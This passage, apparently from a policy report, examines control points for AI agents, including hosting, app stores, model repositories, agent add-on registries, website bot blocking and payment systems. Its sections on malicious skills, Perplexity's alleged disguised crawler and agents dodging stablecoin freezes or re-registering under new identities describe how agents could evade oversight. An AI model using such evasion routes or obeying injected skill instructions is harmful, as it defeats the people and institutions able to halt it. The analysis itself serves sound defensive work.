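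Microsoft also withdrew its services too late to keep the data. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted, and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft controlled everything the unit kept with it, but it depended on journalists for detection, and a customer of this size could apparently switch providers almost at once. A provider that wants to stop a customer from moving has to act before the customer knows about the investigation. Acting that early is harder to justify when the evidence is uncertain, and honest customers would lose the chance to object.

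### Hosts that ignore complaints

Even ordinary hosting companies can be slow to act on abuse. In a 2011 experiment, Marie Vasek and Tyler Moore reported hacked websites that were spreading malicious software. After 16 days, 62 percent of the sites they had reported in detail were clean, compared with 45 percent of those they had not reported. Reports without details made almost no difference. Many of the site owners were victims themselves, and an operator trying to keep an agent running would presumably cooperate less.

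Some hosts deliberately ignore complaints and charge extra for doing so, which is known as *bulletproof hosting*. McColo, a company in California, housed the machines that controlled several of the largest spam networks. In November 2008 a journalist showed evidence of this to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, and both cut it off. Spam worldwide fell by roughly two-thirds overnight, but the spammers rebuilt elsewhere, and by Google's count spam returned to its earlier level within about four months.

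The share of users who switch to another provider depends on when it is measured. About two-thirds of the world's spam relied on the hosting company McColo. Nearly all of that spam stopped the day McColo was cut off, but almost all of it had returned by the following spring. A delay of a few months may still be useful if defenders use the time to repair a weakness or find the people responsible.

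Sanctions have had similar problems. In July 2025 the United States sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian hosting company that served ransomware gangs. Four months later the US Treasury said that Aeza had moved its internet addresses to a company registered in Britain, and sanctioned that company too.

Arman Noroozian and colleagues were able to study this business in unusual detail because police seized the records of MaxiDed, a bulletproof host, in 2018. MaxiDed rented out servers from hundreds of legitimate hosting companies, so removing any one supplier would have made little difference. But its profit margins were so thin that even a small rise in costs might have put it out of business. A host for AI agents would face higher costs because it would need expensive GPUs instead of the cheap servers that spammers use. If it rented the GPUs from legitimate providers, as MaxiDed did with its servers,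 those providers could still switch them off.

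## App stores, model repositories and websites

A person who runs an agent on a phone or home computer doesn't need a cloud provider, but still has to get the software from somewhere. Most people get phone apps from Apple's or Google's store, open-weight models from a repository such as Hugging Face, and agent add-ons from an online registry. Once the agent is running, it also needs access to websites, which can block it.

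| | Refuse a new listing | Remove a listing | Disable installed copies | Block an agent at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App store | Yes | Yes | Often, but companies rarely do it | Only by disabling the app |
| Model repository | Yes, though checks before publication are light | Yes | No | No |
| Add-on registry | Yes | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Website | Not applicable | Not applicable | No | Yes, if it recognises the agent |

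### How a store controls a phone

An iPhone normally runs only apps with a digital signature that traces back to Apple. Developers therefore have to submit every app and update for review, and Apple said it rejected about 1.9 million of the 7.7 million submissions it reviewed in 2024. Android phones also let owners install apps from outside the store, which is called *sideloading*. Most software on personal computers comes straight from the web, so an agent on a desktop may never pass through a store.

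When a store removes an app, nobody new can download it, but installed copies generally keep working. Apple and Google can disable those too. In March 2011 Google remotely deleted malicious apps from about 260,000 Android phones. In 2019 Apple blocked apps that Facebook and Google had built for their own employees, after reports that both companies had abused the programme that let them bypass the App Store. *Apple Makes Nice With Google and Facebook* (Meyer, 2019) reports that Apple restored them within the week.

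### What happened when stores removed apps

Google removed the social network Parler from its app store on 8 January 2021, and Apple did the same a day later. The analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that Americans downloaded the app 182,000 times on 8 January, up from about 40,000 the day before. Some were presumably hurrying to get it while they could, but Twitter's ban on President Trump that day may also have increased downloads. Installed copies worked until Amazon stopped hosting Parler, which took the whole service offline little more than a day after Apple's decision, so nobody can tell how much the app store removals alone would have reduced its use. Apple readmitted Parler in May, after Parler agreed to hide from iPhone users some posts that it still showed elsewhere.

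TikTok's removal is better evidence of what a store can do alone. An American law barred stores from carrying the app after 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese owner sold it. Fines could reach $5,000 per user, or as much as $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million American users. Apple and Google removed the app on the night of 18 January. TikTok also switched off its American service, but restored it about 14 hours later, when Trump promised not to enforce the law immediately.

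The stores kept TikTok out for 26 days, until 13 February. During that time, people who already had the app could still use it, and from 7 February Android users could download it from TikTok's own website. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found in late January that TikTok's American traffic was only about 10 percent below its earlier level. Some of that drop may have come from users who left during the shutdown. A longer removal would have had more effect, as people replaced their phones and old copies went without updates.

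On 2 October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an iPhone app for reporting sightings of US immigration agents, from its App Store, hours after the Trump administration demanded its removal (Fortune, 2025). The app had grown from about 20,000 users in late June to over a million by that day, according to EFF's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for its developer, Joshua Aaron. Apple told Aaron that existing users could keep the app but could not download it again or restore it from a backup. Aaron lost his own copy when he replaced his phone, and he dropped plans for an Android version. American iPhone owners have no other official source of apps, so the removal ended almost all growth. There is no independent count of how many people still use ICEBlock.

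Apple removed another app, Eyes Up, the same month. The app stores videos of immigration agents' conduct. Its website and Android version were still available in February 2026, according to Rosado and Kreisau Group's *Verified Complaint for Civil Rights Violations* (2026), filed by people whose app or group had been affected. Facebook also disabled a Chicago group where people reported sightings of agents. The group had nearly 100,000 members. Its founder, Kassandra Rosado, opened a replacement the same day, and about 50,000 people had joined by February. The new group vets its members and allows only reports of sightings, so the proportion who joined is at best a rough guide to how many people switch when a group is removed.

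Stores also miss apps that break their rules. Apple and Google both forbid "nudify" apps, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 47 apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's that could do this. People had downloaded them 705 million times, though many of the apps had other uses. Apple removed 28 after the group and reporters contacted it, then readmitted two whose developers had submitted new versions. Google suspended several.

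Nobody appears to have measured how use of nudify apps changed after the removals, but anyone who lost an app could use a website instead. In 2025 the publication Indicator studied 85 nudify websites and found that they averaged a combined 18.5 million visitors a month. The stores covered almost all iPhones, but their reviewers either failed to recognise what these apps could do or approved them anyway.

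### Opening phones to other stores

Since March 2024 the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Apple and Google to let people install apps from other stores, subject to necessary security measures. Japan began applying a similar law in December 2025. People in the EU may therefore be able to get an app elsewhere if it disappears from Apple's store.

Apple still has considerable control over iPhones in Europe. It checks and signs every app, including those sold through rival stores, and can withdraw its approval. In 2025 it withdrew approval from iTorrent, a file-sharing app available to Europeans through an independent store called AltStore PAL. Apple said it was complying with rules on government sanctions. The EU's law makes it harder for Apple to block apps as a matter of taste, but Apple can still block those it considers malicious or illegal.

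In August 2025 Google announced that developers would have to prove their identity before most Android phones would install their apps, even those sideloaded from outside its store. It planned to start in four countries in September 2026, and later promised a way for experienced users to accept the risk and install unverified apps. The requirement would make it harder to distribute a harmful agent under a false name, but it would also hinder dissidents who have good reason to publish apps anonymously.

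### Removing a model from a repository

Hugging Face is the largest repository of open-weight models, with more than two million. It scans uploaded files for malicious code but generally does not test what a model can do before publishing it. It can require users to identify themselves before downloading a model, and it can delete a model or close an uploader's account.

In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a researcher had trained on abusive posts from an internet forum. People had already downloaded it more than a thousand times, and copies remained available elsewhere. The following year somebody leaked the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had shared only with approved researchers. Meta sent takedown notices to Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, but people kept sharing the files directly with each other.

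Removing a model inconveniences people who rely on the repository. Many programs fetch a model from Hugging Face by name, so when Runway deleted its popular image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024, some of those programs stopped working. Users soon uploaded another copy, and developers only had to change the address. Replacing a very large model may take longer, because few volunteers can afford to distribute 1.4 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3, to everyone who wants it. Companies can easily afford to. An American order to Hugging Face would not bind ModelScope, a Chinese repository run by Alibaba.

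People also move models between repositories. In May 2025 the image-model site Civitai banned models made to depict real people, and by July journalists had found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, where users had reuploaded them. Researchers at Oxford had earlier counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes, most of them on Civitai. The counts used different methods, but the gap suggests that many models did not reappear on Hugging Face, at least in the first two months.

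Deleting a model is most effective in the first hours, before many people have copied it. After that, it mainly stops people who would use the model only if it were easy to find. That can still help against deepfakes, since many people who make them have little skill or patience. But a criminal group that wants a particular model for hacking can keep its own copy.

### Malicious add-ons for agents

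Agents gain new abilities from add-ons. A *skill* is typically a folder of written instructions, sometimes with code, that tells an agent how to do a task such as managing a calendar. A *connector* links the agent to an outside service, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Installing either from a stranger is risky because the agent may follow the instructions or run the code with all the access its owner has given it.

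In early February 2026 the security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the public registry for the free agent OpenClaw, and found that 341, or 12 percent, were malicious. Most belonged to a single campaign. They posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, and their instructions told users to first install a program that stole passwords and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill.

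ClawHub deleted malicious skills, let users report others, and began scanning every upload with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. Scanning works best on programs that resemble known malware. It is less reliable when the attack is written in ordinary English and tells the agent to send its owner's files to a stranger, as OpenClaw's developers acknowledged when they introduced the scans. Another security company, Snyk, found 76 malicious skills across ClawHub and a second registry that month, and eight were still available when it published its results.

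Deleting a listing did not clean the computers of people who had installed the skill, or recover their passwords. The same problem arose in September 2025 with a connector for the email service Postmark. Its developer published 15 harmless versions, then added a line that secretly copied every email to an outside address. The developer deleted the connector from the public registry after Koi exposed it, but installed copies kept forwarding mail until users removed them. Registries could reduce this damage if agent software regularly checked a list of banned add-ons and disabled any that were installed, as web browsers already do with dangerous extensions.

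Registries can protect people who would install a harmful add-on unknowingly, but they do little to stop people who want one. A skill can be a page of text, so a fraudster can write one, or ask a model to write it, and never submit it to a registry.

### How websites recognise agents

Websites have long posted a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid, but obeying it is voluntary. A visitor's software sends a *user-agent string*, a short text that names the program, but it can easily send a false one. Sites therefore look for other signs of automation, such as requests that arrive faster than a person could make them or come from a data centre. These signs are weaker when an agent works through its owner's browser, because it shares that person's internet address and login.

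An honest agent can identify itself more reliably by signing its requests, under a draft standard called Web Bot Auth. The operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other on its website. The agent uses the secret key to sign each request, including the address of the site and an expiry time, and tells the site where to find the public key. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature, which is hard to forge, unlike the broadcast from a drone's Remote ID. OpenAI has used this method for its ChatGPT agent.

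A valid signature shows who operates the agent, but not whether the operator is using it for an honest purpose. An operator banned from a site could also return with new keys unless those keys are tied to a lasting identity. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on.

Network companies can apply a block across many sites at once. Cloudflare handles traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites. Since July 2025 it has blocked AI crawlers, which collect pages in bulk for AI companies, on new customers' sites unless the owner allows them. In December 2025 it said it had stopped 416 billion requests from AI bots in five months. Most of these rules target crawlers rather than agents doing tasks for users, but the same equipment can also block agents, and a site owner can turn this on without any technical skill.

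In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI company Perplexity of disguising its crawler as an ordinary Chrome browser when sites blocked it, and estimated that the disguised crawler made 3 to 6 million requests a day. Perplexity denied the accusation and said Cloudflare had confused its traffic with another company's.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Three months later, Amazon sued Perplexity over the same kind of concealment. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome, and Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would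 have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American anti-hacking law, which penalises anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to temporarily stop its assistant from shopping on Amazon (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). An appeals court suspended the order about a week later (SiliconANGLE, *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon*, 2026) and cancelled it on 4 August.

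The appeals court reasoned that the law applies to a person who accesses a computer, and that the assistant, "however advanced", is a tool. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so it was the user who accessed the site. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to prosecution for browsing with AI. On 10 September the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Perplexity could therefore continue, although the ruling concerned a temporary order and did not decide the lawsuit.

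When Amazon lost its injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, the judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether a different design would count as access. The ruling is therefore narrower than the conclusion in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) that retailers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". A court could treat a dot differently from Comet, because a dot runs on its own cloud computer, so OpenAI's machines contact the shop directly.

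Websites can still enforce their terms of service. Ropes & Gray cite hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn profiles. In 2022 an appeals court held that collecting public data did not violate the hacking law, but hiQ later lost on breach of contract and accepted a permanent ban and $500,000 in damages. A website can use this remedy only against an operator it can find and sue.

Amazon may also keep trying to block agents by technical means, as it has done with Meta's Muse since the dispute began. The ruling does not oblige a shop to serve an agent, but it makes a developer less likely to have broken the hacking law if its agent gets past the block through the user's own browser. This gives developers a reason to choose that design. An open-weight agent that controls a browser on a home computer would be just as hard for shops to recognise and, unlike Comet's assistant, would not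 depend on a company's servers.

### Lawful speech and rival products

Critics object that a government can use these control points to suppress speech it could not ban directly. Pam Bondi, then the US attorney general, said officials had contacted Apple "demanding they remove" the ICEBlock app. *Free Speech, Jawboning, and Aaron v. Bondi* (Calvert, 2026) places the case in a line of disputes over *jawboning*, in which officials press private companies to silence someone else. The US Supreme Court held in 2024 that officials may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it.

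Apple replied that it wants its store to be safe and had acted on information from law enforcement about risks to officers. Google said it had removed a similar app for breaking its policies and that the Justice Department had not approached it, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Apple and Google remove ICE tracking apps after pressure by Trump administration* (2025). The risk to officers is a less convincing reason for removing Eyes Up, because its moderators review each video before publishing it and agents would normally have left the scene by then.

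In April 2026 a federal judge in Chicago found that officials had coerced Apple over Eyes Up and Facebook over Rosado's group (Law & Crime, 2026). *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, May 2026) forbids officials to pressure either company but does not require the companies to restore anything. Aaron's separate case, in which the government argues that Apple had its own reasons to remove ICEBlock, was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Aaron v. Bondi*).

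Governments elsewhere use the same power far more often. Apple reported removing more than 1,700 apps in 2024 at the request of foreign governments, and says it has to obey the law wherever it operates. Some of those requests surely concerned fraud or illegal gambling, but the ability to remove a dangerous agent within hours also lets a store remove a protest app just as fast. Requiring officials to obtain a court order and publish it would make abuse harder, though it would cause some delay in a real emergency.

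The other objection is that these companies favour their own products. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon's ban was meant to stifle AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and earns money from advertisements that an agent may ignore. Amazon called Comet's conduct "a textbook violation" of the law, and has argued that agents should identify themselves and respect a shop's decision not to deal with them. News publishers supported Amazon in a brief from the News/Media Alliance (2026). Civil-liberties groups, including the Knight First Amendment Institute, urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the law (*Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*).

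Apple and Google defend their control of phones mainly on security grounds. Google says it found over 50 times as much malware in apps from the open web as in its own store. That is a good reason to check apps for malware, but not to take a commission on their sales or to exclude a competitor.

A shop has a stronger case for blocking an agent if it admits rival agents that identify themselves and behave well. Before Perplexity launched Comet, Amazon told the company that it would not authorise its AI products, so Perplexity had little to gain by identifying its assistant. If shops refuse every outside agent, honest developers have the same reason as dishonest ones to disguise theirs, and signed requests will do little to distinguish them.

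## Payment systems and agent identity

A shop can refuse payment from an AI agent it does not recognise. An agent without an owner also has to keep paying for its own computing, and Ball, writing on Hyperdimensional, sees this as the main natural limit on the spread of such agents. Holding one copy of Kimi K3 takes 18 H100 chips, which would cost $1,080 a day at an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour.

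An agent that rents servers needs customers who can pay it, somewhere to keep the money and a provider that accepts it. Ball expects some agents to do odd jobs on freelance sites, where competition would push their pay down to little more than their running costs, and many to turn to crime because it pays better. An agent earning so little more than its costs could not go without income for long. It might instead run on hacked servers, though the owners of expensive chips are likely to notice someone else using them. Payment controls matter much less for an agent on a home computer, because the computer's owner pays for the electricity.

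### Following the money behind spam

The best evidence on payments as a control point comes from email spam. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), traced everything a spammer needs to make money, from the web address in the email to the delivery of the goods. They wanted to find the stage with the fewest alternatives.

Between August and October 2010 the researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam. Automated browsers visited the sites, and software grouped pages with similar content. The team focused on medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software, and found 45 sales programmes behind about 69,000 domain names. A sales programme runs the online shop, takes payment and arranges delivery. Spammers advertise the shop and typically earn 30 to 50 percent of each sale.

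Visiting a site does not reveal its bank, so the researchers also attempted 120 purchases, using a new prepaid Visa card for each. Banks authorised 76 of the purchases, and 56 went through. The card issuer could tell them which bank had acted for the seller. One order involved six countries. The domain came from a Russian registrar, the machine that looked up its address was in China, and the shop's web server was in Brazil. The payment page was in Turkey, the bank was in Azerbaijan, and the product arrived from India ten days later.

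Only 13 banks acted for the sellers in those 76 transactions. Three banks handled payments for over 95 percent of the goods, measured by volume of spam, and one of them, Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan, handled over 60 percent. These percentages assume that every site in a programme used the same bank, which the test purchases supported with two exceptions.

### Why banks were harder to replace than servers

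Other parts of the business were concentrated too. A single Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40 percent of the domains. But domains were easier to replace than banks, because a spammer could buy a new domain at once and had far fewer banks to choose from.

| What the seller loses | Possible replacements | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | About 900 accredited registrars | Often under $1, within minutes |
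| Server | Thousands of hosting companies and millions of hacked computers | As little as $30 a month for a virtual server |
| Bank account for card payments | The few banks willing to take such customers | Days or weeks, with setup fees and possibly the loss of money held by the old bank |

Banks are cautious because they are liable for the sellers they serve. If a customer disputes a payment and the seller has disappeared, the seller's bank has to cover the refund. Visa or Mastercard can also fine the bank or expel it from the network. Banks that accept high-risk sellers therefore commonly hold back 10 percent of those sellers' revenue for 90 to 180 days. A large seller that loses its account may forfeit more than $1 million.

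The sellers also had no good substitute for cards, which most of their Western customers used. Levchenko and colleagues continued buying for another four months. Many programmes changed banks during that time, but mostly to banks already identified, and only one new bank appeared.

The researchers suggested that American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks that served spammers. Test purchases could update the list of those banks faster than sellers could open new accounts. American card issuers had already blocked some online gambling payments in a similar way.

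### What happened when the card networks acted

In June 2011 Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk, required banks that took on new high-risk internet sellers to have at least $100 million in capital, and raised its fines. Trademark owners could also make a test purchase and report it to the card network, which would find the seller's bank and tell it to act. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 programmes over two years, completed 429 orders and obtained details of about 170 complaints. In all but a few cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

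Sellers usually stayed in business after losing an account. The researchers compared 48 accounts that had received complaints with 185 that fell out of use without one. After a complaint, 69 percent of the sellers' next payments went through another bank, compared with 46 percent without one. The researchers could buy nothing more from 21 percent of sellers after a complaint and 18 percent without one. On average, complaints forced sellers to pay to switch banks but barely increased the number that stopped selling.

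Pirated software was the exception. One software company complained about all the programmes selling its products and about each new account they opened, until even banks that specialised in risky customers had little reason to accept them. After 6 of the 16 software accounts that received complaints disappeared, the researchers could buy nothing more. Several programmes closed, and one participant wrote on a Russian-language forum that "the sun is setting" on the business. Two others survived by selling only other companies' products, which left the company with no grounds to complain.

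Online pharmacies had more money and found more ways around the rules. Some telephoned new customers or demanded a copy of their identity card to exclude investigators making test purchases. This also drove away real buyers, and one advertiser reported that only about 10 percent of orders still went through. Others disguised payments under a false business category, a practice that grew from about 10 percent of pharmacy transactions in 2010 to close to 70 percent by mid-2012. Sellers who tried PayPal or bitcoin instead had little success.

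Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that undermining the payment systems of people who take websites offline for a fee could similarly limit what they did and make accepting payments riskier.

Spammers depended on card payments because they sold to ordinary shoppers, who relied on cards. But an agent that sells its work to businesses, cryptocurrency traders or other agents could accept payments that don't pass through a bank.

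### Tornado Cash, a program nobody could switch off

In 2022, the US government tried to control such a system, Tornado Cash, which is a set of programs on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger that thousands of computers maintain. Such blockchains are meant to be censorship resistant. *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025) defines this as keeping access to them "unhampered".

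Anyone can see payments in ether, Ethereum's currency, moving from one address to another. A Tornado Cash user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ether, into a shared pool and later withdraws it to a new address. If 1,000 people have each made the same deposit, an observer with no other information has a one in a thousand chance of guessing whose money is coming out. In 2020 Tornado Cash's developers gave up their power to alter the programs that run the pools, so they could not have switched the programs off even under a court order.

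On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury prohibited Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash, alleging that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion. According to Ledger Insights' *NY Fed paper*, the alleged total included at least $455 million stolen for North Korea. Critics replied that $7 billion was roughly all the money that had ever gone through Tornado Cash, including the savings of people who only wanted privacy.

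*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of the sanctions up to December 2023. Average weekly deposits fell from about 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, a combined drop of 72 percent. New addresses making deposits fell from about 297 a week to 70. Each user's privacy depends on how many others use the service, so the decline also weakened the privacy of those who stayed. The sanctions may not explain the whole decline, because the comparison has no control group and the earlier period includes a cryptocurrency boom. But use dropped abruptly when the Treasury announced the sanctions.

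The amount of money in Tornado Cash's pools recovered better than the number of transactions. The three smaller pools together held about 2,400 more ether on average after the sanctions than before, while the largest held about 4,300 less. Tornado Cash therefore remained usable, especially for people moving small sums.

### Who complied with the sanctions

Although nobody could stop the programs, many companies stood between them and their users.

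| Party | Its part in a transaction | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Website operators | Gave users a simple way to reach the programs | The main websites went offline |
| Cryptocurrency exchanges | Swap ether for ordinary money | Some blocked transfers involving Tornado Cash |
| Block builders | Assemble transactions into batches, called blocks | Many carried on for a year, then stopped |
| Block proposers | Choose which block to add to the ledger | The two largest carried on, while some others avoided such blocks throughout |
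| Other computers on the network | Check and store the ledger | No sign that they rejected anything |

Brownworth and colleagues found that cooperation with the sanctions on Tornado Cash generally weakened with distance from the user. It also depended on the law being clear. On 17 August 2023 a federal court upheld the sanctions, and by the end of the month builders responsible for 89 percent of blocks had begun leaving out Tornado Cash transactions. Among the builders studied, one company, Titan Builder, then assembled nearly all the blocks that contained them.

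One willing block builder was enough to keep Tornado Cash working. The builder didn't need extra pay, since blocks with Tornado Cash transactions earned lower fees on average than others. The researchers concluded that the companies still processing these transactions acted on principle. A supplier that objects to censorship is harder for a government to buy off than one that wants money.

### The court ruling and the developers

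Six Ethereum users sued the Treasury over its sanctions on Tornado Cash, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in their favour. The sanctions law allows the government to block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The court held that programs nobody can alter are not property, because nobody can own them or exclude others from using them. It recognised that criminals misused Tornado Cash but said changing the law was a job for Congress. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

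Two of the software's three founders were convicted. A Dutch court found Alexey Pertsev guilty of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He appealed and was released under electronic monitoring in February 2025. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. American prosecutors also charged the third founder, Roman Semenov, who had not been arrested by August 2025.

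Prosecutors have an easier task when a mixing service has an operator. Roman Sterlingov ran Bitcoin Fog, which took custody of its customers' bitcoin, so arresting him could end the service. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 2026, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. Convicting the developers of Tornado Cash, which has no such operator, could only punish them and deter others from writing similar software.

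Tornado Cash is the closest precedent for an agent that nobody can halt, but a self-sovereign agent would be more vulnerable to losing customers because it has to keep paying for computing. Tornado Cash's programs can lie idle for years at no cost to anyone, since each user pays the network's fee for their own transaction. A self-sovereign agent that lost 72 percent of its customers would probably run out of money.

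### How agents pay for things

Most agents today spend their owners' money. Card payments were designed for a person who sees the price and presses a button, so when an agent buys the wrong thing, the bank needs to know what the owner had authorized. Payment and technology companies have been building systems to record what owners allow.

Mastercard and Visa both announced schemes for payments by AI agents in April 2025. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered agent a substitute card number, or token, that works only within limits the cardholder has approved. The bank can cancel the token without replacing the card. In October 2025, Visa added the Trusted Agent Protocol, in which an agent signs its requests so that a shop can distinguish it from a malicious bot. The protocol builds on the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth.

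Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025 with support from more than 60 companies, creates signed records called mandates. If the owner is present, the mandate covers the exact items and price. If the agent will shop alone, the owner signs conditions in advance, such as "two tickets for under $200". Later that month OpenAI and Stripe, a payment company, introduced a system that limits the agent's payment token to one shop and a maximum amount.

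These systems link an agent to a person, since a bank has to identify its customer before opening an account. They can also stop an agent's spending quickly, but they only affect agents that join them. An agent that types an ordinary card number into a checkout page looks much like a person doing the same.

Cryptocurrency suits an agent without an owner better than a bank account does, because a program can create its own wallet in a fraction of a second without an identity check. In May 2025 the exchange Coinbase launched x402, a payment protocol that lets a website respond to a request with a price. The agent then sends the money and repeats the request, without needing an account or card. Agents usually pay in *stablecoins*, cryptocurrencies that a company issues and promises to exchange for ordinary money, typically at a dollar each.

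### Freezing an agent's money

A stablecoin has an issuer, and the largest issuers can freeze coins at any address. The coins stay in the wallet, but the owner cannot move them. After the Tornado Cash sanctions, Circle froze about $75,000 of its USDC coins at the listed addresses. Its larger rival Tether at first declined, saying no authority had asked it to, but in December 2023 began freezing the coins of everyone on the US sanctions list. A US law passed in July 2025 requires issuers to be able to freeze coins when they receive a lawful order.

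Stablecoin issuers regularly freeze funds. According to AMLBot, a company that traces cryptocurrency, Tether froze about $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2025, and Circle froze about $109 million. Freezing can take time, however, because several people at Tether have to approve it, and the first step is visible on the blockchain before the freeze takes effect. AMLBot reported in 2025 that owners had moved about $78 million during these delays. An AI agent that constantly watched the blockchain could move its funds within seconds of seeing the first step.

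An AI agent could also convert its stablecoins into ether or bitcoin, which have no issuer to freeze them. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, mostly in ether. Two months later, according to Bybit's chief executive, less than 4 percent of the stolen money had been frozen, although investigators could trace more than two-thirds. Tracing helps because an exchange or cloud provider can refuse money that it recognises as stolen. An agent that earned its ether honestly and then committed a crime would be harder to identify this way, unless someone had linked the wallet to the agent.

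### Identifiers for agents

Several researchers have proposed making that link in advance. In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues suggested giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, to which others could attach information such as its past incidents. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed adapting the technology behind "Sign in with Google" buttons. An agent would carry one credential for itself, one for its user, and a third stating what the user had authorised it to do. A website could check all three before letting the agent act.

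Ball's September 2026 scheme goes further by including agents that have no user. On Hyperdimensional, he compares an agent's identifier to an American's Social Security number, which stays the same for life. People would need identifiers too. When an agent contacted a business or ordered a product, everyone involved could see whose agent it was, and that person would be responsible for negligent or malicious use.

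Self-sovereign agents would have their own identifiers. An agent that obeyed the law could trade freely, while one that committed crimes would lose access to legitimate businesses and have its assets frozen. Ball thinks a complete ban would push these agents towards crime, and he wants honest work to be the better option for them. By default, he would still bar them from some activities, such as buying houses or operating a bulldozer, and would generally make it difficult for them to affect the physical world.

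Ball considers assigning the identifiers either to each instance or to the model. Under the second option, if enough agents running a model committed crimes, every self-sovereign agent running that model would be blacklisted worldwide. He expects AI agents to do most AI research within a few years, and thinks collective punishment would give them a reason to make future versions of themselves behave well.

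An agent identified as an instance could start a fresh copy and register it under a new number. Punishing every instance of a model would avoid that problem, but it would penalise honest agents for crimes committed by other instances. With an open-weight model, anyone could also alter the weights slightly and argue that the result was a different model. Registries could make fresh identities costly by adapting the card industry's practice of holding back some of a merchant's revenue. A self-sovereign agent would leave a deposit when it registered and lose it if it committed a crime. The deposit would also ensure that there were funds to freeze.

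Nobody has built such a system. Ball expects a federal scheme to fail because the government lacks competence and Americans distrust national identification, so he looks to a company or non-profit, possibly one that does not exist yet, working with government.

### Stolen and borrowed names

An identifier is only as reliable as the check behind it. North Korean workers have used stolen American identities to get remote jobs of the kind an AI agent could do. An Arizona woman sentenced in July 2025 had helped them get jobs at 309 American companies. The scheme used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million. She kept the employers' laptops in her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. Employers, and in many cases banks, had accepted the stolen identities.

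A persistent identifier would limit how often a criminal could reuse a stolen name, because a flag from one company would reach all the others. The identifier would not prevent the first use, and the flag would also harm the name's innocent owner. An agent could also pay somebody to register it. That would at least give investigators someone to question, and the risk of prosecution would raise the price of such help.

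### Privacy

A system that ties every agent to a person would also record much of what that person does. South Korea tried something similar for people in 2007, when it began requiring large websites to verify the identity of users who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of two popular Korean sites, and the following year the constitutional court struck the rule down as a restriction on free speech.

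Ball wants to preserve anonymous speech, though not anonymous access to large-scale computing or synthetic DNA. He suggests that a social network could verify that an account holder is human without learning who they are. Cryptographers know how to do this. An issuer checks a person once and gives them a credential, and the person can later prove that they hold one without revealing which one it is.

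An agent's identifier is meant for cases where the agent does harm, but if the user is anonymous, it fails unless someone can connect the credential to a name. Any organisation that can do this can also expose a dissident, and thieves will try to steal its records. The Clipper chip's stored keys raised the same problem in the 1990s. Requiring several organisations to act together to identify a user would reduce the risk of abuse but slow investigations.

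### Agents that never register

A blacklist affects only agents that have something to lose by being on it. A criminal agent can skip registration and pretend to be a person. Its lack of an identifier would stand out only if real customers had to prove they were human, which would put the burden of finding a few unregistered agents on everybody else. Registering honest agents can still leave investigators with fewer unknowns to check, as with Remote ID for drones.

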